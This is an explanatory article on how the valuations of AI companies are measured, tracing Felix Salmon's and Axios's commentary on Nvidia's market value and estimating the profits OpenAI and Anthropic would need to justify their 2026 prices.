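# Felix Salmon on the valuations of AI companies, from Nvidia to OpenAI and Anthropic

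## Who is Felix Salmon, and what does an AI company's valuation measure?

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist who writes for Bloomberg News and hosts Slate Money, a weekly podcast on business and finance from the online magazine Slate. He was chief financial correspondent at the news site Axios from 2018 to 2025, and the prices investors put on artificial intelligence companies rose steeply during his last two years there.

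Nvidia designs the chips that most AI systems run on. Its shares trade on the stock market, and their combined value first reached $1 trillion on 30 May 2023. Only six companies had reached that value before, according to *Nvidia stock soars to join the 'Trillion-Dollar Club'* (Tully, 2023). Nvidia passed $4 trillion in July 2025, according to *Nvidia breaks the $4 trillion ceiling* (Nusca, 2025), and $5 trillion that October. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both grew with money from private investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) that *Anthropic had the largest IPO ever* (Rascoe and Mulvey, 2026) described as a record.

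News reports call all of these figures valuations, but they come from different kinds of transaction and don't all mean quite the same thing.

### Salmon's career

Salmon has blogged about finance since 1999. He worked for the business magazine Condé Nast Portfolio and then spent five years at Reuters, where in 2012 he won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism. In 2009 he wrote a cover story for Wired about the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the financial crisis. He left Reuters in 2014 for Fusion, a television channel and website aimed at young adults, and began hosting Slate Money the same year.

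Salmon joined Axios in August 2018 and wrote the weekend edition of its Axios Markets newsletter. His book *The Phoenix Economy*, about work and money after the pandemic, came out in 2023. On 16 May 2025, Roush reported that Salmon would leave Axios at the end of the month (*Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon is departing*, 2025). On 22 October, Roush reported that Bloomberg News had hired him as a senior writer (*Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer*, 2025).

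AI is one of Salmon's many subjects. A student journal interviewed him for The Confluence's *The Lesson Banks Won’t Teach* about his criticism of financial literacy courses.

### What he has written and said about AI companies

Salmon's author page at Axios, *Felix Salmon*, lists the last few stories he wrote there. One of them, *How AI could end the ETF boom* (19 May 2025), concerns AI. An ETF, or exchange-traded fund, is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. Salmon argued that AI will soon let people build their own baskets, which would make thousands of expensive niche funds obsolete. He expected the few enormous funds that follow the main indexes to survive because their fees are already very low.

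Nvidia appears in the article as an example of a misleading chart. The brokerage Public had released a tool that turns an idea into a portfolio and shows how that portfolio would have done over ten years. When Salmon asked it to copy the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the copy appeared to have grown by 3,761 percent, against 248 percent for the index itself. The tool had given Nvidia a 5.5 percent share of the portfolio, which was right for Nvidia's size in 2025 but far too much for its size in 2015, so the chart showed the gains from a huge early bet on the decade's big winner. The Daily Upside's *AI-Built Indexes for Anyone* credited Salmon with spotting the flaw. The article offers no opinion on whether Nvidia's price was too high.

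Axios published several pieces about AI valuations in these years, but none of those discussed here can be tied to Salmon by name. *Nvidia's $2 trillion market cap looks bubbly* (2024) compared the company with the internet stocks of 1999, and *Nvidia's high will eventually come down* (2024) attributed its profit margins to shortages that were bound to ease. Archived copies of both omit the byline, and Salmon's author page goes back only to May 2025. He may have written them, but their arguments can safely be credited only to Axios. Axios (2024) credited a short item that put Nvidia at $2.9 trillion to reporting by his colleagues Ina Fried and Hope King. *What the OpenAI valuation means for stock investors* (2025) appeared in August 2025, after Salmon had left Axios.

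His later commentary on the subject is mostly spoken. He usually hosts Slate Money with the journalists Elizabeth Spiers and Emily Peck, and the episode most relevant to valuation is "Spice World", from 4 April 2026. Slate describes the three hosts discussing OpenAI's new $122 billion funding round, its lessons about private and public markets, and the "astronomical valuations" of OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX. In the September 2025 episode "Three-Headed AI Unicorn", they discussed Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend money on data centers full of Nvidia chips. The episode description mentions the argument that the AI boom is a bubble and why the deal might feed it. A December 2025 episode covered Disney's $1 billion investment in OpenAI and rumors of technology companies going public at more than $1 trillion each.

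Several episodes from 2026 deal with AI's effects on other companies' shares and sales:

- On 7 February the hosts discussed why a small Anthropic release had wiped billions off the value of software companies.
- On 18 April they explained why a plan by Allbirds, a maker of sneakers, to move into AI infrastructure was cleverer financial engineering than it sounded.
- On 2 May the subject was Alphabet, Google's parent company. It had reported $110 billion in quarterly revenue, and the hosts gave reasons to doubt that figure as a sign of future growth.
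- On 16 May they turned to the demand for chips, which Slate summarized by calling semiconductors the "It Girl of the global economy."

Two March episodes were less about money. The 7 March episode covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the 14 March episode was a general conversation about AI with the technologist Paul Ford. Slate's summaries give the topics of all these discussions but rarely separate Salmon's opinions from those of Spiers and Peck.

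### How a private company gets its price

Larkspur, an invented private AI company, has 540 million shares, held by its founders, staff and early backers. It raises $6 billion by selling 60 million new shares to investment funds at $100 each. At that price, its 600 million shares come to $60 billion. This is its **post-money valuation**, the value a funding round implies for a private company, including the new money. The pre-money valuation leaves out the new $6 billion, so it is $54 billion. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 round, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Announces $122 Billion Additional ‘Committed Capital’* (2026), gave a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Subtracting the $122 billion of new commitments leaves $730 billion.

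A few funds paid $6 billion for a tenth of Larkspur, after talks with a seller who chose which funds to invite. Nobody paid $60 billion for the whole company. A fund that thought $100 a share was absurd stayed away, and its opinion had little effect on the price.

The funds may also have bought something better than an ordinary share. Private investors often ask for a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back first if the business is sold or closes down. If Larkspur does badly and a rival buys it for $30 billion, dividing that equally among 600 million shares would give $50 a share. With a preference, the funds first take back their $6 billion, or $100 a share. The owners of the other 540 million shares divide the remaining $24 billion and get about $44 a share.

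A share with this protection is worth more than one without it. The post-money valuation is the price of a protected share multiplied by the total number of shares, protected or not, so it can overstate what the whole company would sell for. These preferences usually lapse when a company goes public.

Staff who hold shares in a private company cannot sell them on an exchange, so companies sometimes arrange a **secondary sale**, in which employees or investors sell existing shares and the company receives nothing. If Larkspur's employees sell 20 million shares at $150, they collect $3 billion. Larkspur's bank balance stays the same, but its reported valuation rises to $90 billion (600 million shares at $150 each). Fortune (2025) reported that in autumn 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, in a sale OpenAI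 had designed to keep people from leaving.

A private company has no regularly updated public price between deals. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic raises $30B at a $380B valuation amid bubble fears* (2026), and at $965 billion in its next funding round, in May. Its shares weren't traded on an exchange, so there was no exchange price for March or April.

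### How a listed company gets its price

Suppose Larkspur now lists its 600 million shares on a stock exchange, and the latest trade is at $200. Its **market capitalization**, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is $120 billion. The calculation is similar to the one for a funding round, but a much wider group of people sets the price, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy and any holder can sell on any trading day. Skeptics can also sell the stock short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and profiting if the price falls before they buy them back. A listed company must publish audited accounts, so buyers and sellers can check its revenue and profit.

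Market capitalization can change very fast. Nvidia's rose by $277 billion on 22 February 2024, the day after the company reported its earnings, which Axios described as the largest one-day gain in Wall Street's history. The newsletter article *Bitcoin, Bonds, and the Extraordinary Cost of Wall Street’s Manufactured Prosperity* (Waters, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $270 billion on 4 December 2026.

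You can't tell a company's size from its share price alone. When Nvidia split each of its shares into ten in June 2024, every holder had ten times as many shares, each worth a tenth as much, and the company's market capitalization did not change. Market capitalization values every share at the latest price, but only a small part of a company's shares changes hands on a given day, and the owners would not get that price if they all tried to sell at once.

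### Setting a price against revenue and profit

Larkspur took in $3 billion last year. It is growing quickly, and last month it took in $500 million. Twelve such months would bring in $6 billion, which Larkspur reports as its **run-rate revenue**, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Companies choose different periods. Anthropic multiplies the revenue of the previous 28 days by 13, as Evans (2026) explains in *31 June 2026*. A run rate is neither a record of a year's sales nor a forecast. It will be too low for the coming year if the company keeps growing, and too high if customers leave next month.

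The **revenue multiple** is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. At the $60 billion valuation from its funding round, Larkspur's multiple is 20 based on last year's revenue and 10 based on its run rate. Both are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which revenue figure it uses.

For a profitable company, investors more often use the **price-earnings ratio**, which is market capitalization divided by annual profit. If the listed Larkspur, valued at $120 billion, earns $3 billion a year, its ratio is 40. Market values and profits that Daring Fireball published in April 2026 give ratios of about 15 for Berkshire Hathaway, the investment conglomerate, and about 45 for the retailer Walmart. A company that loses money has no meaningful price-earnings ratio, so for a young AI company, investors often have only the revenue multiple.

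Neither ratio includes the future, which is what a buyer of shares is paying for. To compare money in the future with money now, investors use a **discount rate**, the yearly return they require, to convert future money into today's value. At a rate of 10 percent, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. For a longer wait the rule is:

value today = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

An investor might expect Larkspur to pay out nothing for ten years and then be worth $240 billion. If she requires a return of 15 percent a year because the business is risky, the company is worth about $59 billion to her today, close to what the funds paid. If she requires only 10 percent, the same forecast makes it worth about $93 billion. A high price can therefore reflect large expected profits, a low required return, or both, and it's impossible to tell from the price alone how much each contributes.

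### Valuations from 2023 to 2026

The table below includes prices from funding rounds, a secondary sale and stock-market trading. The date of OpenAI's 2026 round comes from a post on the technology forum Hacker News, *OpenAI closes funding round at an $852B valuation* (surprisetalk, 2026). The post-money basis of Anthropic's May figure comes from another post there, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation* (meetpateltech). Nvidia's $5 trillion figure comes from Semafor's *Nvidia hits $5 trillion valuation* (2025).

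Anthropic's May figure predates its public offering in November 2026, so it is still a private company's price.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Nvidia | $1 trillion | Market capitalization | Tully |
| 23 February 2024 | Nvidia | $2 trillion | Market capitalization | Axios |
| September 2024 | Nvidia | $2.9 trillion | Market capitalization | Axios |
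| **End of May 2025** | **Salmon leaves Axios** | | | Roush |
| July 2025 | Nvidia | $4 trillion | Market capitalization | Nusca |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | Secondary sale | Fortune |
| 29 October 2025 | Nvidia | $5 trillion | Market capitalization | Semafor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | Funding round | Semafor |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | Post-money valuation | Daring Fireball |
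| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | Post-money valuation | Evans |

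## Was Nvidia overvalued at one, two and three trillion dollars?

Salmon has discussed Nvidia's price mainly on Slate Money. In *Rainbow Rage*, an episode from about the time the company first reached $1 trillion, he, Peck and Spiers talked about the soaring stock and what it meant for the future of AI. In *Nobody's Gonna Stop Nvidia*, on 1 June 2024, when Nvidia was approaching $3 trillion, the three hosts and the technology podcaster Alex Kantrowitz discussed why the company would not slow down any time soon.

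Nine days later Axios, where Salmon still worked, led one of its newsletters with almost the opposite forecast. It was one of several Axios articles between 2023 and 2025 that questioned Nvidia's price and made predictions specific enough to check. The bylines of these articles have not survived.

### The first trillion

Nvidia was worth $360 billion at the end of 2022. On 30 May 2023 it passed $1 trillion during trading but closed at about $990 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia briefly joins the $1 trillion club*. A week earlier the company had reported quarterly revenue of about $7 billion, and its shares had opened 26 percent higher the next morning.

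Keyes, a columnist at the Irish business site The Currency, calculated that Nvidia was trading at 132 times its EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and the declining value of equipment. No other company of that size had a similar multiple. Keyes thought it would be more normal for a tiny company with great promise.

Axios' *Nvidia stock's AI-fueled rise puts it on trillion-dollar club's doorstep* raised the possibility of a "sugar-rush peak" and cited Tesla as a warning. Tesla's stock rose 19,000 percent in the ten years to its November 2021 peak, then lost more than half of that gain. But Axios also noted that Nvidia's sales and profits were already growing, so its price was not based only on hope. That August, Tully (2023), in *Nvidia’s A.I.-fueled profit beat has investors cheering*, still saw "serious valuation problems."

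Nvidia had earned $4.8 billion in the four quarters to April 2023, so a buyer at $1 trillion paid about 209 times its annual profit. Over the next four quarters it earned $42.6 billion. The buyer had paid about 23 times that profit, roughly half the ratio at which Walmart traded in 2026.

### Two trillion and the "bubbly" article

When Nvidia reached $2 trillion in February 2024, Axios called the price "bubbly" and said that demand for its chips was "probably at its peak right now." A global shortage of advanced processors had let Nvidia charge a premium, which Axios thought was much more likely to shrink than to last. Axios expected competitors to arrive eventually and said a research breakthrough might reduce the need for Nvidia's best chips.

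Axios wrote that internet stocks had collapsed even though the internet, like AI, was no fad. It also cited the pandemic, when investors assumed that video calls and food delivery would keep growing at the same pace forever.

The claim about peak demand was badly wrong. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $22.1 billion, and it reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Axios had accused investors of reacting to the obsessions of the moment instead of predicting future profits, but if anything they had predicted too little profit.

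### Three trillion and the bottleneck argument

The June 2024 article made a more careful case. It led Axios's AI+ newsletter on 10 June, under a headline about Cisco's routers (Axios, 2024). The archived copy has no byline, but Salmon is a less likely author because his newsletter was Axios Markets.

The argument starts with a shortage of top-end chips. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all wanted more than Nvidia could supply, so they bid up the price. High prices gave Nvidia very high profit margins, which gave other companies a reason to design their own chips. As those chips reached the market, buyers would have alternatives and Nvidia would have to charge less.

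If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of production, is 75 percent. If a rival's chip forces the price down to $25,000, the margin falls to 60 percent, but the profit on each chip halves, from $30,000 to $15,000. The company then has to sell twice as many chips to earn the same profit. A modest fall in margins can therefore do a lot of damage to a share price.

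Nvidia's gross margin did fall, but only a little, from 78.4 percent in the last quarter before the article to 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026. The company expected 71 to 72 percent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its regulatory filing. Over the same period, quarterly revenue more than quadrupled, from $26 billion to $115.8 billion. This outcome is close to the best case Axios had described, in which demand grew so fast that Nvidia and its rivals could all prosper, though Axios had warned that this was not guaranteed.

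### The comparison with Cisco

Cisco sold the routers that companies needed to get online in the 1990s. Its share price quintupled between 1998 and 2000, as Axios recounted, and then collapsed over the next two years, when there was a glut of hardware and a downturn reduced demand. At its peak, Cisco traded at roughly 200 times its annual profit, about the same multiple as Nvidia at $1 trillion. Unlike Cisco's profits, Nvidia's later grew enough to justify its price.

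A supplier's profits can still disappear if its customers can't make money from what they bought. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) repeated an estimate by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that companies had spent about $50 billion on Nvidia's chips since the boom began, while generative AI start-ups had brought in only $3 billion in sales. The comparison is a little unfair, since large companies also use the chips for their own products, and a chip bought this year can earn revenue for several years. But it shows this weakness in Nvidia's position better than a share-price chart does.

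### Why the share looked cheaper as it rose

The ratios in the table use Nvidia's profit over the four quarters it had most recently reported at each step, except for December 2026. That ratio uses the latest quarter's profit multiplied by four, which makes it somewhat lower than a full year of past profits would. The revenue and profit figures come from the company's filings.

| Date | Market capitalization | Annual revenue | Annual profit | Price-earnings ratio |
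|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $1 trillion | $25.9 billion | $4.8 billion | 209 |
| February 2024 | $2 trillion | $60.9 billion | $29.8 billion | 67 |
| June 2024 | $3 trillion | $79.8 billion | $42.6 billion | 70 |
| July 2025 | $4 trillion | $148.5 billion | $76.8 billion | 52 |
| October 2025 | $5 trillion | $165.2 billion | $86.6 billion | 58 |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.3 trillion | $463 billion | $261 billion | 13 |

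Between May 2023 and February 2024, Nvidia's share price doubled and its profit rose about sixfold, so the ratio of price to profit fell by two thirds. Relative to its profit, Nvidia was much cheaper at $2 trillion than it had been at $1 trillion, despite the higher share price.

The step to $3 trillion was different, because the price rose slightly faster than profit did. Fortune put the ratio of price to profit at well over 100 that June. Based on the profits Nvidia had reported by then, it was 70, which is still high enough that investors expected more than good results. In August 2024 Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had grown 122 percent in a year, which beat analysts' forecasts, but the stock fell 7 percent anyway, as GZERO Media's *Nvidia’s high-flying earnings aren’t good enough* described.

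### DeepSeek, and who gains from cheap AI

In January 2025, investors briefly thought that the research breakthrough Axios had warned about in 2024 had arrived. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said it had spent a fraction of OpenAI's budget. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $600 billion of market value.

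The next morning's Axios Markets took the other side, leading with the headline "DeepSeek's great news" (Axios, 2025). The archived copy names two editors but not the writer. Salmon may have written it, though he usually wrote the weekend edition and this was a Tuesday.

Axios observed that the sell-off was selective. Apple gained more than $100 billion on the day Nvidia lost $600 billion. A longer version of the piece, *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world*, added that each stock index fell roughly in proportion to Nvidia's weight in it. The Dow Jones index, where that weight was small, rose.

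Axios concluded that cheap AI was good news for business as a whole because most companies will buy AI and far fewer will sell it. If a good model needs fewer chips and less electricity, a bank or a retailer can get the same work done for less money and keep the difference as profit. Companies that sell AI, or the equipment for it, lose some of their pricing power.

Axios connected this to "positive returns to scale," the idea that a company becomes harder to compete with as it grows, so its margins keep rising. Many software companies work this way, because writing a program is expensive and another copy costs almost nothing. Investors had put enormous sums into AI companies partly because they expected the same pattern, in which the lab that spent the most would have the best model, win the most customers and be able to outspend everyone again. A cheap model from a small lab undermines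 the assumption that the biggest spender will have the best model. Axios cited its business editor, Dan Primack, who had suggested in Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* (2025) that Silicon Valley's investment in foundation models might never pay off.

There are good objections to this:

- Cheaper AI can lead to more spending on AI. If the price of a task falls by half and people then ask for four times as many tasks, total spending doubles. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument at the time.
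- The biggest customers may care more about speed than cost. The analyst Gene Munster, quoted in Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path*, said that they wanted a faster way to human-level AI, not a cheaper one.
- Nvidia and OpenAI are both "sellers," but their interests differ. A price war between AI labs hurts OpenAI, and it may help Nvidia if every lab still needs chips.
- Some buyers of AI also compete with it. The software companies whose shares fell after Anthropic's release in February 2026, which Salmon discussed on Slate Money, could all buy cheap AI, and investors sold them because their customers could too.

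Even within Axios there was some doubt about how much had changed. Axios (2025) wrote in that same Tuesday's AI+ newsletter that everyone would still need Nvidia's chips, though perhaps not as many as they had assumed. Nvidia's shares rose 8.8 percent that day, according to the Wikipedia article *AI bubble*, but were still about 10 percent below where they had started the week.

### What the technology companies spent

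In the DeepSeek article, Axios also told readers they could "be sure" that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were all revisiting their capital expenditure plans that week. The four companies had been expecting to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips inside them.

If they did, they decided to spend more. The four companies reported capital expenditure of roughly $400 billion for 2025. Early in 2026, three of them, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, told investors to expect a combined total of about $500 billion for the year. Alphabet later announced it would raise $80 billion for its AI projects, partly by selling stock. Salmon, Spiers and the guest host Mary Childs discussed the logic of that decision on Slate Money.

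Much of this money goes to Nvidia. Its sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 52 percent of its revenue. So what the DeepSeek article said about Nvidia has held up poorly. The article's argument about buyers is harder to judge, because a bank that saves money with AI doesn't report the saving separately.

### From five trillion to the latest price

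In July 2026 Nvidia's shares fell even though analysts were raising their profit forecasts. DeLong, in *NVIDIA since 2012*, quoted a Bloomberg report by Jeran Wittenstein and Rainier Harris that put the stock at 18 times the next year's expected profit, its lowest ratio since early 2019. By that measure it was cheaper than Hershey, the chocolate maker. Investors had moved their money to memory-chip makers such as Micron and to Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel.

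DeLong, an economist, attributed the move to scarcity. The companies that make whichever part of a data center is hardest to get earn most of the profit, and by 2026 that part was memory. This is a better version of the bottleneck argument than the one Axios made in 2024, because it doesn't require Nvidia's margins to collapse. Axios had also expected the whole AI market to pull back when Nvidia fell, but some of the other chip companies' shares doubled or tripled.

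The price recovered by early October, when Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported a record high. But on 30 October Nvidia closed at $4.93 trillion and Apple overtook it, as investors worried about AI spending, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026).

Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, noted that the underlying business remained strong. When the board reinstated Huang later that month, the company gained more than $950 billion in market value in a day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). Swings of this size had little to do with Nvidia's chip sales. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but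 Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) also describes Huang as chief executive on 1 December.

On 4 December the shares fell again, to $136.81 during trading, which valued Nvidia at $3.3 trillion, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*英伟达股价跌幅超过9%*, 2026).

Nvidia looks cheap at about 13 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. A ratio that low usually means investors doubt the profit will last, and there are reasons for doubt. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an economist's warning that AI companies' soaring earnings might be unsustainable. DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted an analysis that found Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together booked $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in early 2026, largely from paper increases in the value of their investments. But such gains can't explain much of Nvidia's latest quarterly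 profit, because its operating income of $77.5 billion was larger than its net profit of $65.3 billion.

The bigger risk is that customers stop ordering, which is how Cisco's shareholders lost so much. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and it will owe that money even if orders fall. It has also begun to help customers pay, announcing partnerships in August 2026 with Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to* (2026).

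Nvidia clearly wasn't overvalued at $1 trillion, since a buyer's stake has more than tripled. A buyer at $2 trillion, who Axios warned might end up unhappy, has gained about 65 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the S&P 500. The case for overvaluation is strongest at $3 trillion. Someone who bought in June 2024 has gained only about 10 percent in two and a half years, compared with 38 percent for the index, even though Nvidia's profit is now about six times as high. But in early October 2026 the same investor had nearly doubled their money, so whether Nvidia looks overvalued at $3 trillion depends heavily on the date chosen for the comparison.

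## What would OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn to be worth their prices?

Salmon has discussed OpenAI's finances on the Slate Money episode *Spice World* and on Big Technology's *Economics of OpenAI, Tesla’s Robotics Pivot, Hedonic Treadmill*. On the latter, he, Spiers and Peck were guests and talked about the company's costs and possible paths forward. The published summaries of these episodes give no figure for what OpenAI should be worth. Salmon has no known article or episode about Anthropic's public offering, or estimate of the profits either company would need to justify its price.

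Estimating what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to be worth their prices takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Since Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, there has been much better evidence to compare the estimate with.

### The terms of the funding rounds

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit still controlled the company, and investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). Investors can justify paying a higher price when they have a right to a refund.

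In August 2025 OpenAI was still raising a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation while it prepared the employee share sale at $500 billion. According to Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025), investors would pay the higher price because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved most of the cheaper shares, and the others wanted more than the $8.3 billion left for them. They could get more only by buying from employees.

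Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its 2026 round, and wealthy clients of three banks put in about $3 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI, so they may accept a price that a pension fund would refuse.

Anthropic's price rose faster. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) puts it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $965 billion in May 2026, almost sixteen times the March 2025 figure. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the May round and then filed confidentially to go public (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*).

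### Revenue multiples

| Date | Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

OpenAI took in $300 million in August 2024, or $3.6 billion a year at that rate. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, cited a forecast of $3.7 billion for all of 2024, which lowers the multiple to 42. Fortune (2024) instead used OpenAI's forecast of $11.6 billion for 2025 and got a multiple of 13.

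The $24 billion is OpenAI's reported $2 billion a month multiplied by twelve. Peers, a columnist at the technology site The Information, noted that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate in April was more than double its mid-February level. That is consistent with the $14 billion in the table.

Anthropic has since reported $11.56 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, or $46 billion at an annual rate, so its $47 billion run rate in the middle of that quarter was about right.

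Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation grew by a factor of 2.5 and its run-rate revenue by a factor of 3.4, so its multiple, the ratio of valuation to revenue, fell. Nvidia's price-earnings ratio also fell on the way to $2 trillion, because its earnings grew faster than its share price. A lower multiple does not necessarily make a company a bargain, because the company may have less growth ahead. If a company will one day have $200 billion of revenue, it has about fourteenfold growth ahead when revenue is $14 billion, but only about fourfold when revenue is $47 billion, so a buyer should pay less for each dollar of current revenue in the second case.

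### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI looks much more expensive than Anthropic in the table, but the companies count revenue differently. Both sell some of their AI through partners, mainly cloud companies. Evans pointed out that Anthropic's run rate includes the partners' share of those sales, while OpenAI's excludes it.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $25. Anthropic's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $75. If investors value that business at $2,000, the valuation is 20 times gross revenue and about 27 times net revenue.

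PitchBook (2026), a research firm that tracks private companies, put the gap between the two companies' multiples at 13.6, which accounted for roughly $340 billion of OpenAI's valuation. It concluded that most of the gap was an effect of accounting. If the whole correction came from Anthropic's revenue, partners would have to keep at least a quarter of that revenue for the conclusion to hold. That would be a large share, so OpenAI was probably somewhat more expensive for its size.

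### From a price to a required profit

A revenue multiple doesn't tell a buyer how much profit the company needs to make. A second calculation does. If investors pay a price V and want a yearly return r for T years, then:

profit needed in year T = V × (1 + r)^T ÷ price-earnings ratio in year T

An investor who buys Anthropic at $965 billion and wants a return of 15 percent a year for ten years needs the company to be worth about 4.05 times as much, or $3.9 trillion, in 2036. If its shares then trade at 25 times annual profit, Anthropic must earn about $156 billion a year. On the same assumptions, OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, must earn about $138 billion a year.

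The next table changes one assumption at a time for Anthropic.

| Change | Profit needed |
|---|---|
| None (15 percent, ten years, ratio of 25) | $156 billion |
| Required return of 10 percent | $100 billion |
| Required return of 20 percent | $239 billion |
| Five years instead of ten | $78 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 15 | $260 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 35 | $112 billion |

The five-year figure is the smallest, but Anthropic would have to reach it by 2031.

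For comparison, Berkshire Hathaway earned $67 billion in 2025, Samsung $29 billion, Walmart $22 billion and the drugmaker Eli Lilly $21 billion, according to figures collected by Daring Fireball. Together they earned less than $156 billion. Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, up from $4.8 billion in the year to April 2023. So a company can grow that much, and in far less than ten years, but very few ever have.

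The $156 billion is in 2036 dollars, which is $122 billion in today's dollars if prices rise 2.5 percent a year. The formula also ignores new shares. If Anthropic issues 2 percent more shares each year to pay its staff, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, and the required profit rises to $190 billion. Dividends would lower the required profit, because investors would receive part of their return before 2036.

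The revenue needed depends on the profit margin. If Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar as profit, it needs about $625 billion of revenue. That is roughly nine times its rate in the third quarter of 2026, and growth of 25 percent a year for ten years would reach it. Anthropic recently grew by more than 25 percent in a single quarter, so earning a lasting 25 percent margin may be harder than reaching that revenue.

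### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). (An S-1 is the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.) Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, and not from running the business. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made Anthropic record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no money.

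Excluding that charge and several others, including staff pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It also took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had noted that the company expected positive cash flow only in 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

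Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the data center capacity that trains and runs its models. Tully found that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars, but it still has to pay its staff and all its other expenses from what is left after compute.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed to 47 percent from 144 percent the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic had run short of capacity and spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It said this compute costs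 significantly more than compute under its long-term deals. The loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The adjusted margin, which leaves out those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That's a small sum so far, but it fits Axios's argument after DeepSeek that cheap AI hurts the companies that sell it.

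Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter that relays news agency reports, gave the schedule:

- About $70 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate.
- Nearly half of the total falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year.
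- About $214 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel.

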